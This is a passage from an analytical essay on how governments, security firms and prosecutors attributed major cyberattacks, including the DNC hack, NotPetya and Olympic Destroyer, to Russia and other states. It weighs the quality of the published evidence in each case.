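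WikiLeaks had published many of the committee's emails, and its founder, Julian Assange, encouraged a different theory, that a DNC employee had leaked them. In an interview quoted in IT Pro's *US officially accuses Russia of leaking DNC emails* (2016), he brought up the murder of Seth Rich, a 27-year-old DNC employee. He said that his sources took risks, but refused to say who they were. He gave no evidence that Rich had leaked anything, and the insinuation was hard to disprove because he had not actually claimed it.

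### Why the government waited

Reuters, relayed by IT Pro, reported on 3 August that the FBI already suspected a Russian state-backed group when it first contacted the DNC in autumn 2015. That suspicion must have concerned Cozy Bear, since Fancy Bear did not get in until April 2016. It therefore did not establish who had given the emails to WikiLeaks, which was the most important question by August.

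James Comey, the FBI director, drafted a newspaper article that month accusing Russia. Officials from several agencies debated it, and it never appeared. Egloff attributes most of the delay to a fear of seeming to interfere in the election. An accusation from a Democratic administration would have helped the Democratic candidate, and voters might have dismissed it for that reason. The federal government also had no established way to coordinate a response with the states, which run American elections, and the agencies could not decide what to do after an accusation. On 22 September two Democrats in Congress, Dianne Feinstein and Adam Schiff, issued their own statement accusing Russia.

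While officials were still silent, Trump said in the first presidential debate, on 26 September, that the hacker might be Russia, China or a person weighing 400 pounds. Egloff thinks the debate gave these alternatives a large audience, and that newspapers used the stolen emails with fewer scruples because no official had called the leak foreign interference. Both effects are plausible, but he infers them from general research on how political leaders influence news coverage and does not measure them for this case.

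On 7 October the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) finally published a three-paragraph statement. DHS and ODNI (2016) wrote that the intelligence agencies were "confident" that the Russian government had directed the recent thefts of emails. They were more cautious about the leaks, which they called "consistent with the methods and motivations of Russian-directed efforts". Many other culprits could also fit that description, including anyone imitating Russian methods. The officials also believed that only Russia's most senior officials could have authorised the operation. This was an inference about how Moscow works, based on the operation's scope and sensitivity, and they did not claim to have seen an order.

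In the same statement, DHS and ODNI declined to blame the Russian government for probes of several states' election systems, although most came from servers operated by a Russian company. They had traced the machines but could not yet say who was using them. The distinction was sensible, and it suggests that they had evidence beyond Russian-looking servers for their other accusation, but they published none of it. The statement contained no malware, no addresses and no mention of the GRU.

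The October statement did not convince Trump either. On 11 December, as president-elect, he told Fox News that the intelligence agencies had "no idea if it's Russia, or China, or somebody". This suggests that the earlier silence was not the only reason for the doubts. By then members of Congress, ordinary citizens and several members of the Electoral College, which formally chooses the president, were asking for more information. ODNI's *Statement on Requests for Additional Information on Russian Interference* (2016), issued on 16 December, referred them to the October statement and promised to release the findings of a new review in the coming weeks, as far as protecting sources and methods allowed. The electors voted on 19 December, before those findings were released.

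### GRIZZLY STEPPE and the Vermont utility

On 29 December President Obama announced sanctions against Russia, and DHS and the FBI published a technical report called GRIZZLY STEPPE. The White House had described the report as a tool to help organisations find and block Russian hackers on their own networks, though many people expected it to contain the missing evidence. Lee, who had worked on such cases in American intelligence, judged it by its stated purpose in a blog post. He found that most of the text discussed attribution instead, and that the indicators of compromise published with it had no visible connection to the conclusion.

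His complaints were specific. The report's list of names for Russian operations mixed hacking groups such as APT28 and Sandworm with malware such as BlackEnergy, and included "Powershell Backdoor", a general type of tool that many attackers use. At least 30 per cent of the internet addresses in the report belonged to rented servers, proxies and exit points of Tor, an anonymity network that anyone can use. The report gave no dates for the hackers' use of each address, although addresses change hands constantly. It included fingerprints for about 30 malicious files but connected only two of them to a named family of malware. It did not separate declassified findings from material that private companies had already published. Eight of its thirteen pages were general security advice.

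An indicator is useful only if innocent traffic rarely matches it. Aharon Chernin's company, Perch Security, automatically fed the government's indicators into its customers' monitoring systems. He told CyberScoop (*DHS slammed for report on Russian hackers*) that within seconds the "Russian threat" was popping up everywhere. Some of the indicators could set off an alarm when an employee opened a Yahoo email account. FireEye told its customers not to use the list directly. Christopher Porter, a manager there, said the list mixed real APT28 and APT29 activity with traces that had no special connection to Russia.

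A DHS official replied that Russian hackers deliberately hide among ordinary users and that a match was only a reason to look further. This was a reasonable defence of including shared addresses, but Chernin pointed out that DHS had loaded the indicators into its automatic sharing system without that warning. CrowdStrike's list in June had been much shorter and showed which group and tool each item belonged to.

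The confusion reached the newspapers within days. Burlington Electric, a utility in Vermont, checked its systems against the indicators and found a match. Over the New Year's weekend, The Washington Post reported that Russian hackers were trying to penetrate the electricity grid. State and federal officials had briefed the governor and one of Vermont's senators. The paper corrected itself on Monday. Officials had told the company that the traffic was "not unique" to the utility and might be harmless, since the address was not always connected to malicious activity. The company complained that officials had improperly given inaccurate information to the press.

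Lee thought other companies would learn from the Vermont story that government indicators were unreliable, and that if they reported a match, someone might leak it. The second lesson would do more damage in the long run, because investigators depend on victims coming forward.

GRIZZLY STEPPE also gave sceptics about the DNC hack better grounds for criticism. According to Fortune (2016), Carr wrote that the report added nothing to the call for evidence that the Russian government was responsible. He was right about the report, and Lee and Porter agreed that it failed to prove the case, but both considered the case itself strong. Lee based his view on years of published research into the groups' behaviour, tools and infrastructure across hundreds of victims. He also thought a false flag very unlikely, because nobody had ever caught one state posing as another to attack a third. That argument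 was weaker, since a successful deception would not appear in the record, and Olympic Destroyer became a known counterexample a year later.

The episode complicates Egloff's dispute with Rid and Buchanan over whether publishing detail helps an accuser. Porter thought the errors gave "significant ammunition" to critics who were already sceptical, which resembles Egloff's account of Sony. But Porter and Lee objected to detail without dates, sources or labels, and asked for better detail. DHS provided some in February 2017 in its *Enhanced Analysis of GRIZZLY STEPPE Activity*, which concentrated on the two groups' activity in 2015 and 2016. Lee praised the new version, but it came six weeks after the original, when the mistakes had already made the news.

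### The assessment of 6 January 2017

A week after GRIZZLY STEPPE, the government published a declassified version of the review it had promised, along with ODNI's *Background to “Assessing Russian Activities and Intentions in Recent US Elections”* (2017). The CIA, the FBI and the NSA had written the review together. ODNI said the public version's conclusions were identical to those of the secret version, but it had removed the supporting intelligence to protect sources and methods.

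The agencies made several judgements and were more confident in some than in others. News reports often reduced these to a single finding, that Russia had interfered to help Trump.

| Question | What the agencies concluded | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Who hacked the DNC? | Russian intelligence had access from July 2015 until at least June 2016, and the GRU had taken large volumes of data by May 2016 | None stated |
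| Who leaked the files? | The GRU used Guccifer 2.0 and the website DCLeaks.com, and passed material to WikiLeaks | High (all three agencies) |
| Did Putin order it? | He ordered a campaign to undermine faith in the election and damage Clinton | High (all three agencies) |
| Whom did he prefer? | He and his government developed a clear preference for Trump | High (all three agencies) |
| Did he try to help Trump win? | They aspired to improve Trump's chances, when possible, by discrediting Clinton | High (CIA and FBI), moderate (NSA) |

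The agencies stated the hack as a fact, so the missing confidence rating does not mean they were unsure of it. ODNI explained that analysts use phrases such as "we assess" to mark a judgement, and the sentences about access to the DNC have no such phrase. The agencies probably had strong evidence, but an outsider could not tell what it was. The document has no file fingerprints or server records, and it does not identify which Russian service got in first, in July 2015.

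The agencies had become much more definite about the leaks. The *Joint DHS, ODNI, FBI Statement on Russian Malicious Cyber Activity* (2016), issued on 29 December, still quoted the October wording, "consistent with", but eight days later the agencies had high confidence. They cited Guccifer 2.0's contradictions and false claims about his identity, as well as press reports suggesting that more than one person had used the name. They also noted that DCLeaks had published material from email accounts that the GRU had targeted in March. For WikiLeaks, the agencies offered its reputation for publishing authentic documents as a motive for using it, and described its friendly relations with RT. They did not explain how the files had got from the GRU to WikiLeaks, the step that Assange's hints called into question.

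Readers could follow more of the reasoning about Putin's wishes, because it drew partly on public sources. Putin had blamed Clinton for the 2011 and 2012 protests against his government, Russian state media had attacked her, and he had welcomed Trump's stated policy of working with Russia. These facts make a preference for Trump believable, but they do not show that Putin ordered anything. Any direct evidence of an order stayed in the classified version.

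The NSA agreed with the other two agencies that Putin had tried to help Trump, but it had only moderate confidence in that judgment. The document did not explain why the NSA was less confident than the others, and later reviews returned to this question. Readers could easily mistake the difference in confidence for disagreement with the conclusion. They could also easily overlook it, because the headline "Russia hacked the DNC" could be true even if the agencies had misjudged what Putin hoped to gain.

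The agencies did not try to estimate whether Russia had changed the result of the election, and DHS judged that the systems it had seen Russian hackers target were not involved in counting votes. The longest part of the document was an annex, written in 2012, about RT's coverage of that year's election and the Occupy Wall Street protests. Anyone could check the annex by watching the programmes, but it had almost nothing to do with who had broken into the DNC.

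### The servers

Critics also objected that the FBI had never taken possession of the DNC's servers. They argued that investigators, if they had not examined the machines, had simply accepted the word of a company the Democrats were paying.

CrowdStrike confirms that the servers stayed with the committee throughout. Its staff copied every byte of the hard drives, a process called imaging, and copied the computers' memory as well. The FBI asked for forensic information in June 2016. With the committee's permission, CrowdStrike supplied indicators of compromise and continued to share material, including copies of hard drives, until December. The company says it provided all the evidence and analysis the FBI requested and never refused a request. This is CrowdStrike's account of its own conduct, and it does not settle whether the committee itself had refused the FBI anything.

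For most forensic purposes, a good image of a drive is as useful as the drive itself. It preserves deleted fragments as well as ordinary files, and an examiner can compare digital fingerprints to confirm that the copy has not changed since it was made. A memory image can be better than the physical machine, because switching a computer off destroys what was in its memory. On 13 June, CrowdStrike and the committee's lawyers told the FBI that they had identified Russian hackers, whom they finished removing that day. Images from before the clean-up would show more than the servers did after it.

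Investigators who work from a disk image still have to trust whoever made the first copy. The image's fingerprint shows whether anyone has altered it since, but not whether anyone planted files on the drive beforehand. Seizing the hardware in June would not have solved this, since CrowdStrike had already spent six weeks in the network. Someone who suspected CrowdStrike of inventing the evidence would need a source that the company did not control. The FBI's own observations in 2015 were one such source, but they covered only the earlier intruder. For Fancy Bear and the leaks, the independent evidence was mostly the other firms' work outside the DNC's network and the intelligence that the agencies kept secret.

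CrowdStrike's evidence had a more important gap, which became widely known in 2020 when Congress released testimony by Shawn Henry, a senior executive at the company. He had "a high degree of confidence" that the Russian government was behind the intrusion. But no sensor on the network had recorded the files leaving, so CrowdStrike had inferred the theft from circumstantial traces. The company says this is normal, because victims usually call investigators after the thieves have gone. Still, CrowdStrike had more direct evidence of who had been inside the network than of who had taken the documents. The agencies wrote without qualification that the GRU had taken them, so they presumably relied on other evidence.

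Having the servers would probably not have closed that gap, because the most useful record would have been of traffic leaving the network, and Fancy Bear had been deleting logs on the machines themselves. There was no DNC server to seize for one later theft. According to the special counsel's report that CrowdStrike cites, the GRU copied about 300 gigabytes from the committee's cloud account in September 2016.

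## NotPetya and Olympic Destroyer, 2017 to 2018

On 27 June 2017, the day before Ukraine's Constitution Day, malware later called NotPetya disrupted Ukrainian banks, power companies, airports and the metro. It soon spread to companies around the world. Nearly eight months later, Britain, the United States and several allies blamed Russia within about a day of each other. In the Sony and DNC cases, a single government had asked the public to trust it. This time the accusers also cited each other's agreement, but how much that agreement adds depends on where each government got its evidence.

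### How NotPetya spread and what it cost

The attackers got in through M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian program for preparing tax returns. Kerttunen and Hemmelskamp (2023), who reviewed the case for the European Repository of Cyber Incidents, write that M.E.Doc was one of only two programs approved for companies working with the government. The attackers had put a back door into its update process, so customers infected their own computers by accepting what looked like a routine update.

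Once inside a network, NotPetya could spread in two ways. One was EternalBlue, a method of breaking into Windows machines through a flaw in their file-sharing system. The NSA had kept the flaw secret for its own use, and a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked the agency's tools in April 2017. Microsoft had released a patch a month earlier, but many organisations hadn't installed it. The other was Mimikatz, which collects login details from a computer's memory. If an administrator had logged in to an infected machine, NotPetya could use those details on other computers, including patched ones, so patching alone would not have stopped this second route. Kerttunen and Hemmelskamp nevertheless put much of the blame on bad patching.

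NotPetya spread through local networks, unlike the WannaCry worm, which had used the same exploit to spread across the open internet in May. It reached companies that had never used M.E.Doc because they had private connections to networks that did.

NotPetya showed victims a ransom demand resembling that of Petya, genuine ransomware from 2016. Ransomware criminals need to be able to restore files, because victims stop paying if word spreads that payment doesn't work. Ordinary ransomware shows each victim a code from which the attacker can work out the right key. Kaspersky's researchers found that the code NotPetya displayed was random, so the attackers could not have recovered a key from it. Victims also had to send proof of payment to a single email address, which the German provider closed the same day. It is hard to believe that attackers competent enough to secretly take over a software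 company's updates introduced both faults by accident, though bad programming might explain one. Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) reported that the attackers had intentionally made the files unrecoverable.

NotPetya infected roughly 200,000 computers, according to the Council on Foreign Relations (2018). Estimates of the cost vary by a factor of about ten. *Responding to "the Most Destructive and Costly Cyberattack in History"* (2018), from the Estonian research institute ICDS, puts it at over $1 billion worldwide and 0.5 per cent of Ukraine's GDP. RNZ's *GCSB condemns major cyber attack* (2018) gives a figure of more than $1.2 billion. These figures are probably too low. The shipping company Maersk lost about $300 million and the drug company Merck up to $670 million, a total of up to about $970 million for two victims out of hundreds.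 Kerttunen and Hemmelskamp cite a White House estimate of more than $10 billion, which is plausible, but the White House did not publish a calculation to support it.

Axios reported, citing the Slovak security company ESET, that NotPetya did 80 per cent of its damage in Ukraine. But CCDCOE's *NotPetya (2017)*, an entry in a legal database run by a NATO-accredited research centre, gives 80 per cent as Ukraine's share of the affected systems. If Ukraine lost half a per cent of its GDP, about half a billion dollars, and the worldwide total was anywhere near $10 billion, then most of the money was lost abroad even though most of the infected machines were in Ukraine.

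### The technical links to earlier attacks

The Ukrainian security service accused Russia's special services of the attack within days, and Russia immediately denied it. Ukraine had been fighting Russian-backed forces since 2014 and had a motive to blame Moscow, so its accusation alone would not have persuaded many doubters. But security companies had begun to publish their own evidence.

On 30 June, ESET connected NotPetya to the group it called TeleBots, also known as Sandworm. In December 2016 the group had attacked Ukrainian targets with a wiper called KillDisk, one version of which demanded an unrealistically high ransom of 222 bitcoins. A few days later ESET added that the attackers had hidden a back door in at least three M.E.Doc updates, issued in April, May and June. Kaspersky, also publishing on 30 June, found that the list of file types NotPetya searched for was similar in content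 and layout to the list in an older KillDisk, used by the BlackEnergy group behind attacks on Ukraine's power grid. Kaspersky described the connection as a low-confidence hunch and asked other researchers to help test it.

The back door was the better evidence of a planned operation, because it showed that somebody had controlled M.E.Doc's updates for more than two months, though it did not identify that person. The list of file types was more direct evidence of identity, but anyone with a copy of KillDisk could have imitated it. The combination of a group that had been attacking Ukraine for years, a second fake ransom demand and another Ukrainian target made the case fairly strong. In October 2018 ESET found further code connecting TeleBots to Industroyer, the malware behind the Kyiv blackout of December 2016.

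Kaspersky's contribution also deserves some weight because it is a Moscow company and had nothing to gain from helping Ukraine blame Russia. Still, neither firm had evidence that the Russian state had ordered the attack. They had linked it to the people behind other attacks, much as the FBI did with the Sony malware, but unlike the FBI they published their comparisons.

### The accusation of February 2018

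In January 2018 The Washington Post reported that the CIA had secretly concluded, with high confidence, that the GRU created NotPetya. Britain publicly blamed Russia on 15 February, and the White House did the same hours later. The two governments had planned to make their statements at the same time, according to Reuters' *White House blames Russia for NotPetya cyberattack*, but a school shooting in Florida delayed the American one. Officials in Washington had also disagreed over whether to make a statement at all. Some worried that if they blamed Russia without punishing it, people would ask why they had not punished it.

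The members of the Five Eyes, an alliance whose agencies share intercepted communications, all issued statements on 15 or 16 February, but they did not all make the same accusation. The UK Foreign Office published *Foreign Office Minister condemns Russia for NotPetya attacks*, the White House released a short text, and the Australian Government (2018) issued a statement. Canada's statement came from its signals intelligence agency, CSE (2018), and New Zealand's, *New Zealand joins international condemnation of NotPetya cyber-attack*, came from its counterpart, GCSB.

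| Statement | Whom it blamed | Basis given |
|---|---|---|
| UK Foreign Office | The Russian military, "almost certainly", and therefore the Kremlin | A high-confidence assessment by the National Cyber Security Centre, and "the broader context" |
| White House | The Russian military, as part of a Kremlin campaign | None |
| CSE (Canada) | "Actors in Russia", for developing the malware | Its own assessment |
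| Australian Government | "Russian state sponsored actors" | Advice from its own agencies, and consultation with the United States and Britain |
| GCSB (New Zealand) | Nobody in its own name; it reported that its partners blamed the Russian government | Its partners' attribution |

None of the governments published a file fingerprint, a server address or any code. The British statement was the most informative, because it separated the intelligence assessment about the Russian military from the government's further judgement about the Kremlin. The American statement was four sentences long.

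Canada's wording, "actors in Russia", was weaker than the rest because it would also cover a criminal gang in Moscow. The Government of Canada's *Canada condemns Russia’s malicious cyber-activity targeting Georgia* (2020) went further and listed NotPetya among malicious activities "by Russia", but the passage does not explain the change.

Journalists left out these differences. Infosecurity Magazine's *Five Eyes Nations United in Blaming Russia for NotPetya* says all the statements blame the Russian military, but those from Canada, Australia and New Zealand do not. The ICDS article says the Five Eyes and Denmark blamed the GRU, although none of the five texts mentions it.

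Kerttunen and Hemmelskamp write that, outside the Five Eyes, Denmark, Lithuania and Estonia blamed Russia, while Norway, Latvia, Sweden and Finland issued statements of support. The US imposed sanctions in March 2018 and the European Union did so in 2020. American prosecutors charged six GRU officers in October 2020.

Dmitry Peskov, the Kremlin's spokesman, called the accusations "unsubstantiated and groundless", RNZ reported. The Russian embassy in London, quoted in TASS's *Russian embassy calls UK Foreign Office’s accusations an attempt to demonize Russia* (2018), called the British claim "not backed by any evidence". This accurately described what the governments had published. Russia also pointed out that Russian firms had suffered, and the oil company Rosneft was among the victims. But a worm that spreads out of Ukraine through private connections can reach any company with business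 there, including Russian ones. The damage to Rosneft suggests that the attackers were careless, but it is little evidence of who they were.

### Whether more accusers mean more certainty

Jeremy Wright, the British attorney general, defended the joint approach in a speech in May 2018, arguing that if more states took part in attribution, "we can be more certain of the assessment". How much certainty they add depends on the evidence or analysis each state contributes.

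If an agency is nine times as likely to accuse Russia of an attack when Russia did it as when it didn't, one accusation moves a reader from even odds to nine to one that Russia did it, or 90 per cent. If five such agencies reach the same conclusion from separate evidence, each accusation multiplies the odds by nine, which brings them to 59,049 to one. But if one agency did the work and the other four repeated its conclusion, the odds are still nine to one, even though the five press releases look the same.

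New Zealand was clearly repeating its partners' finding. *Contested public attributions of cyber incidents and the role of academia* notes that it made no independent assessment. Andrew Hampton, the head of the GCSB, told reporters that the country's partners had "credible intelligence" and that the attack fitted earlier Russian behaviour. Estonia condemned Russia on the same day as Britain, and The Baltic Times' *Estonia condemns Russia's cyberattack against Ukraine* (2018) reported that the condemnation followed the British finding. Australia had advice from its own agencies but also consulted the two main accusers, so a reader can't tell how much its own agencies contributed. Denmark may have added more. According to Fox News' *US, UK blame Russia for 2017 'NotPetya' cyberattack* (2018), its defence minister credited the discovery to both Danish and British intelligence, and Maersk, one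 of the worst-hit victims, is Danish.

Even the British and American assessments may not be independent. The two countries' agencies routinely share intercepts, so both assessments could rest on the same one. If that intercept was misleading, both agencies would have made the same mistake.

An ally that examines shared evidence can still help by noticing a bad translation or an explanation that the first agency missed. Canada's caution is mild evidence of such scrutiny, since it suggests that CSE would not automatically sign what London and Washington had drafted. Wright was talking about states involved "in the work of attribution", a narrower group than those that issued a statement. On that reading his claim is sound, but it covers perhaps three or four of the governments that people counted in February 2018.

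Rupp and Paulus distinguish states that take part in a coordinated attribution from those that support someone else's, whether or not they have made their own assessment. Kenny, in *Case Studies in the Attribution of Cyber Operations to a State*, makes the same distinction for the December 2017 accusation against North Korea over WannaCry. He lists Britain, the United States and Australia as having attributed the attack, and New Zealand, Denmark and Japan as having supported them, though a newspaper would probably have counted all six as accusers.

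Coalitions also serve a political purpose. In *Why Do States Publicly Attribute Cyber Intrusions?*, Egloff explains that they help governments overcome the credibility problem of undisclosed evidence. But a coalition persuades only people who trust its members. Someone in Moscow or Beijing who distrusts the NSA has no reason to treat attributions by its closest partners as independent confirmation. The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, doubted that attributions by so few states would win wider acceptance.

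### The forged clues in Olympic Destroyer

On 9 February 2018, six days before the British accusation, an attack disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. It took down the stadium's Wi-Fi and the Games' website, so some visitors could not print their tickets. Researchers named the malware Olympic Destroyer. Within weeks, security companies had found similarities between it and North Korean, Chinese and Russian malware.

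North Korea was an easy suspect, and the code seemed to confirm it. The part of the malware that destroyed data worked much like a wiper belonging to Lazarus, the name researchers use for the North Korean hackers blamed for the Sony attack. Kaspersky then found what looked like a far better match in the Rich header, a small hidden block of data that Microsoft's programming tools leave in the programs they build. The header records the versions of the tools and how often the programmer used them, so it can help link programs built with the same setup. Few people know it exists. The header in Olympic Destroyer was identical to the one in a Lazarus file, and Kaspersky found it in no other file in its collection, malicious or harmless.

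Kaspersky's researchers had examined an infected server at a South Korean hotel, and what they saw of the attackers' methods did not fit Lazarus. So they checked whether the header matched the program it was attached to. The header indicated that the programmer had used a Microsoft tool from the late 1990s, but the program contained traces of Microsoft code from around 2010, which the older tool could not have put there. Somebody had copied the header from the Lazarus file into the program. Kaspersky published these findings in March 2018 and concluded that the attackers had planted the clue for investigators to find.

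The finding removed the best evidence against North Korea but left the forger unidentified. In principle North Korea could have faked its own signature badly to look framed, though that would have been an odd risk. Michael Matonis, an analyst at FireEye, found evidence about the real culprit by ignoring the wiper and following the booby-trapped documents that the attackers had used to get in. These led him to a web domain linked to the 2016 hacking of American state election systems. In October 2020 the UK government's *UK exposes series of Russian cyber attacks against Olympic and Paralympic Games* attributed the attack to the GRU's Unit 74455, "almost certainly (95%+)", and described the unit's attempt to pass for North Korean and Chinese hackers.

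The forgery weakens any attribution that depends on a single match in the code, including the kind the FBI described after the Sony hack. It weakens the case over NotPetya less, because months of access to M.E.Doc and a long series of attacks on Ukraine are much harder to fake. It also complicates the argument for secrecy. Kaspersky could expose the false clue because it had the malware. If a government had announced a "unique match" with North Korean code but withheld the file, nobody outside could have found the mistake.

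### What states say they owe

In 2015 a UN group of government experts, which included Russians, Chinese and Americans, agreed in its comments on international law that accusations of wrongful acts against states "should be substantiated". Under norm (b) in the group's list of voluntary norms, states should consider all relevant information after an incident, including the wider context and the difficulty of attribution. Rupp and Paulus point out that this leaves governments ample room to decide how to announce their findings.

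Russia and China read "substantiated" as a demand for proof, but the experts did not say to whom an accuser must prove its case, or how. A government could satisfy the wording by keeping good evidence in its files or by showing it privately to the accused. The United States was already arguing in 2016 that the law requires no disclosure, though Brian Egan, the State Department's legal adviser, added that a state must act reasonably on the facts it has. Wright took the same view of disclosure for Britain in the speech in which he defended joint accusations.

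The two lawyers are probably right about the law, since "should" in a report of this kind does not create a duty. Their position is harder to defend as policy, because a state that need not show its evidence can also make false accusations with little risk. This applies to every state, including those that Britain and America distrust. Few of the NotPetya accusers relied on law in any case. According to Kerttunen and Hemmelskamp, only Estonia and later the EU mentioned international law directly.

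### China's accusations against the United States

China has publicly attributed cyberattacks since 2020, and in 2024 and 2025 it published much technical detail. The first series concerned Volt Typhoon, Microsoft's name for a group that the company and Western governments accuse of breaking into American infrastructure for China. In April, July and October 2024, China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center published three reports claiming that American agencies had invented the Chinese connection. The first report tied the group's internet addresses to a ransomware gang. The third report described Marble, a CIA tool that can disguise the origin of malware and insert text in foreign languages.

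Marble is a real CIA tool whose code WikiLeaks published in 2017. The code shows that the CIA could have prepared a false flag, which is relevant after Olympic Destroyer, but neither the code nor the three reports show that it did so in this case.

In January 2025 China's national incident-response team described two intrusions into Chinese organisations. It listed the attackers' addresses and methods, and reported that their working hours matched an American office day. In April the police in Harbin named three people as NSA employees and accused them of attacking the Asian Winter Games. In October the Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of hacking the national centre that keeps China's official time, and the response team described 42 tools allegedly used in the operation.

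Western governments did not accept any of the Chinese accusations, and most Western commentary treated them as propaganda. Some of the doubt was justified. The Harbin police did not explain how they had linked the intrusion to three named people, and outsiders could not examine the victims' machines. But the Chinese reports relied on office hours, rented servers and resemblances to known tools, the same kinds of clue that American prosecutors used against Chinese officers in 2014, and Western readers were much readier to believe them then. The NSA certainly spies on China, so the accusations are not implausible in general. The Chinese reports contained more technical detail than the five NotPetya statements combined but persuaded far fewer people in the West, which is hard to explain unless trust in the accuser counted for more than the evidence.

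### Proposals for an independent investigator

If each side believes only its own agencies, an obvious remedy is an investigator independent of both. In 2017, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called for an international organisation to investigate attacks and publish evidence about the states behind them, modelled on the nuclear inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency. A RAND report sponsored by Microsoft that year suggested a consortium of technical experts and academics, with no governments as members. It would examine major incidents and publish its findings, methods and level of confidence.

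*Contested public attributions of cyber incidents and the role of academia* argues that universities should have a role in attribution. They already use open methods and peer review, and a network across several countries could correct for any one member's national bias. The article's model is the Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto, which investigates spying on activists and journalists. The article acknowledges that the main difficulty is access to data, most of which belongs to governments and companies. Academics who contradict a powerful state also take personal risks.

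Others doubted that a central body was needed. Eichensehr (2019), in *Decentralized Cyberattack Attribution*, defended the existing mixture of companies, researchers and governments, in which several investigators can check one another. Olympic Destroyer supports her view, since the companies that first disagreed about who was responsible also corrected the error. *Managing U.S.-China Tensions Over Public Cyber Attribution* (Levite, Lu and colleagues, 2022), from a joint American and Chinese project, includes an essay that instead takes as its model a 1972 agreement between the American and Soviet navies. Officials from the two sides met privately every year to review dangerous encounters at sea. Similar talks might reveal more evidence to the accused, but they would not give the public any more.

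None of the proposed bodies became a standing authority. The inspectors would have needed access to victims' networks, which companies are reluctant to give. For the hardest questions, such as who gave an order, they would also have needed intelligence. Governments won't give intelligence to an organisation with foreign members, and an organisation that accepted it on trust would no longer be independent. Without it, the inspectors would depend on forensic traces, which attackers can forge. States with strong intelligence agencies also had little to gain from a rival judge, and states that expected to be accused had even less to gain. Rupp and Paulus found that attempts to discuss attribution internationally had led only to an agreement that the UN could consider the subject in future.

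Kerttunen and Hemmelskamp write for a more modest project, an academic repository that records who accused whom and on what basis. It makes accusations easier to compare but still relies on the accusers' own findings.

Joint accusations have become an ordinary tool of diplomacy. *Re-ordering accountability* (2026) identifies twenty between 2015 and 2025. The early ones mostly concerned disruptive attacks linked to Russia, and Chinese espionage became more prominent from 2023. The most frequent form is an endorsement by an alliance or regional body, where a member's signature reveals the least about its own evidence. But joint technical advisories are becoming more common, and they usually list indicators that defenders can look for on their own networks, so outsiders can check more than they could in February 2018. In July 2025 the UN's members agreed to create a permanent forum on state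 behaviour in cyberspace, starting in 2026, but gave it no power to investigate attacks.

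## Indictments and court cases, 2018 to 2024

From 2018, the most detailed public evidence about state hacking came from American prosecutors. The criminal complaint over the Sony attack fills 172 pages, whereas the White House had blamed Russia for NotPetya in four sentences. Prosecutors can publish more than intelligence agencies mainly because they get much of their evidence through warrants, which let them obtain emails, log-in records and payment details from companies such as Google. This power is well known, so publishing the results doesn't expose a secret wiretap. In the complaint, *United States of America v. Park Jin Hyok*, the FBI agent Nathan Shields (2018) describes about 100 search warrants covering roughly 1,000 accounts, and some 85 formal requests to foreign countries. An intelligence agency may have told investigators which accounts to ask for, but prosecutors need not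 disclose the tip in the charges.

Prosecutors also have to accuse particular people of particular acts. They can do so in an indictment or a complaint. A grand jury of citizens approves an indictment after hearing only the prosecution's side. A complaint is a sworn statement that a judge reviews before issuing an arrest warrant. Both require probable cause, a much lower standard than proof beyond a reasonable doubt. As defined, probable cause is also a lower standard than the American intelligence agencies' 2018 definition of high confidence, but Justice Department rules tell prosecutors to charge only when they expect a conviction.

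Charges can also serve diplomacy. When the Justice Department charged six Russian officers in October 2020, John Demers, head of its national security division, called the allegations "a useful lens" for judging Russia's recent offer of a cyber "reset", according to SC Media's *U.S. indicts six Russian officers for NotPetya, Ukrainian blackouts, other attacks*.

### The indictment over the Democratic Party, July 2018

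On 13 July 2018, three days before President Trump met Vladimir Putin, special counsel Robert Mueller charged twelve GRU officers. *United States of America v. Viktor Borisovich Netyksho* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2018) accuses eleven of them of stealing and leaking Democratic files. It charges the twelfth, Anatoliy Kovalev, only over attacks on state election systems, in which hackers took data on about 500,000 voters.

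The intelligence agencies had blamed the GRU as a whole, but prosecutors divided the work between two units and gave their street addresses. They said Unit 26165 broke into the networks and Unit 74455, in a building the GRU called the Tower, helped to publish the files. They alleged that Aleksey Lukashev sent the email that tricked Hillary Clinton's campaign chairman on 19 March 2016, and that Nikolay Kozachek developed the X-Agent malware. Ivan Yermakov, who used names such as "Kate S. Milton", allegedly looked up commands for managing a Microsoft email server during the week when the hackers stole emails from the DNC's server.

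The indictment also describes how the files left the network, which CrowdStrike could only infer. In April the hackers compressed gigabytes of DNC data and moved it to a computer they had rented in Illinois. X-Agent sent victims' keystrokes and screenshots to a rented server in Arizona. American investigators could get warrants for both machines, and may have found evidence there that the committee's own network lacked. But the hackers deleted the Arizona server's login history on 20 June, and prosecutors do not explain how they know who logged in. The indictment also alleges that a Linux version of X-Agent stayed on the DNC network until about October, which contradicts the impression that CrowdStrike had cleaned the network by mid-June.

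The most striking evidence concerns Guccifer 2.0, the supposed lone Romanian. On the afternoon of 15 June 2016, between 4:19 and 4:56 Moscow time, somebody using a server run by Unit 74455 searched for phrases including "worldwide known", "think twice about" and "company's competence". At 7:02 that evening, Guccifer 2.0 published his first post, which contained all three. If the search record is genuine, this is almost certainly not a coincidence. The post was public, but prosecutors did not release the search record.

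Prosecutors also traced more than $95,000 in payments, mostly in bitcoin. Every bitcoin payment appears in a public ledger, which identifies the parties only by strings of characters. The indictment gives one exact amount, 0.026043 bitcoin, which someone requested by email around 1 February 2016. A reader could search the ledger for that amount, but a match would not show who had sent the email. Another pool of bitcoin matters more because it paid for both the server that hosted DCLeaks and a VPN account later used to log in to Guccifer 2.0's Twitter account. That would connect the two personas, but prosecutors did not publish the bitcoin address, so outsiders could not easily trace the payments.

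Unlike the January 2017 assessment, the indictment describes how the emails reached WikiLeaks, which it calls "Organization 1". On 22 June WikiLeaks asked Guccifer 2.0 for new material. On 14 July Guccifer 2.0 sent it an encrypted file with instructions for opening an online archive, and on 18 July WikiLeaks confirmed that it had "the 1Gb or so archive". It published more than 20,000 emails and other documents on 22 July. If authentic, these messages are strong evidence against Julian Assange's hints that Seth Rich was the source, because Rich had died four days before the file arrived.

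Journalists had independently identified one of the units as a hacking operation nine months before Mueller did. Meduza's *Three days before Trump sits down with Putin, the U.S. Justice Department* (2018) reports that in October 2017 The Insider linked Georgy Roshka, a member of Unit 26165, to the hacking of Emmanuel Macron's emails. Roshka is not among the twelve defendants, and the indictment concerns a different victim.

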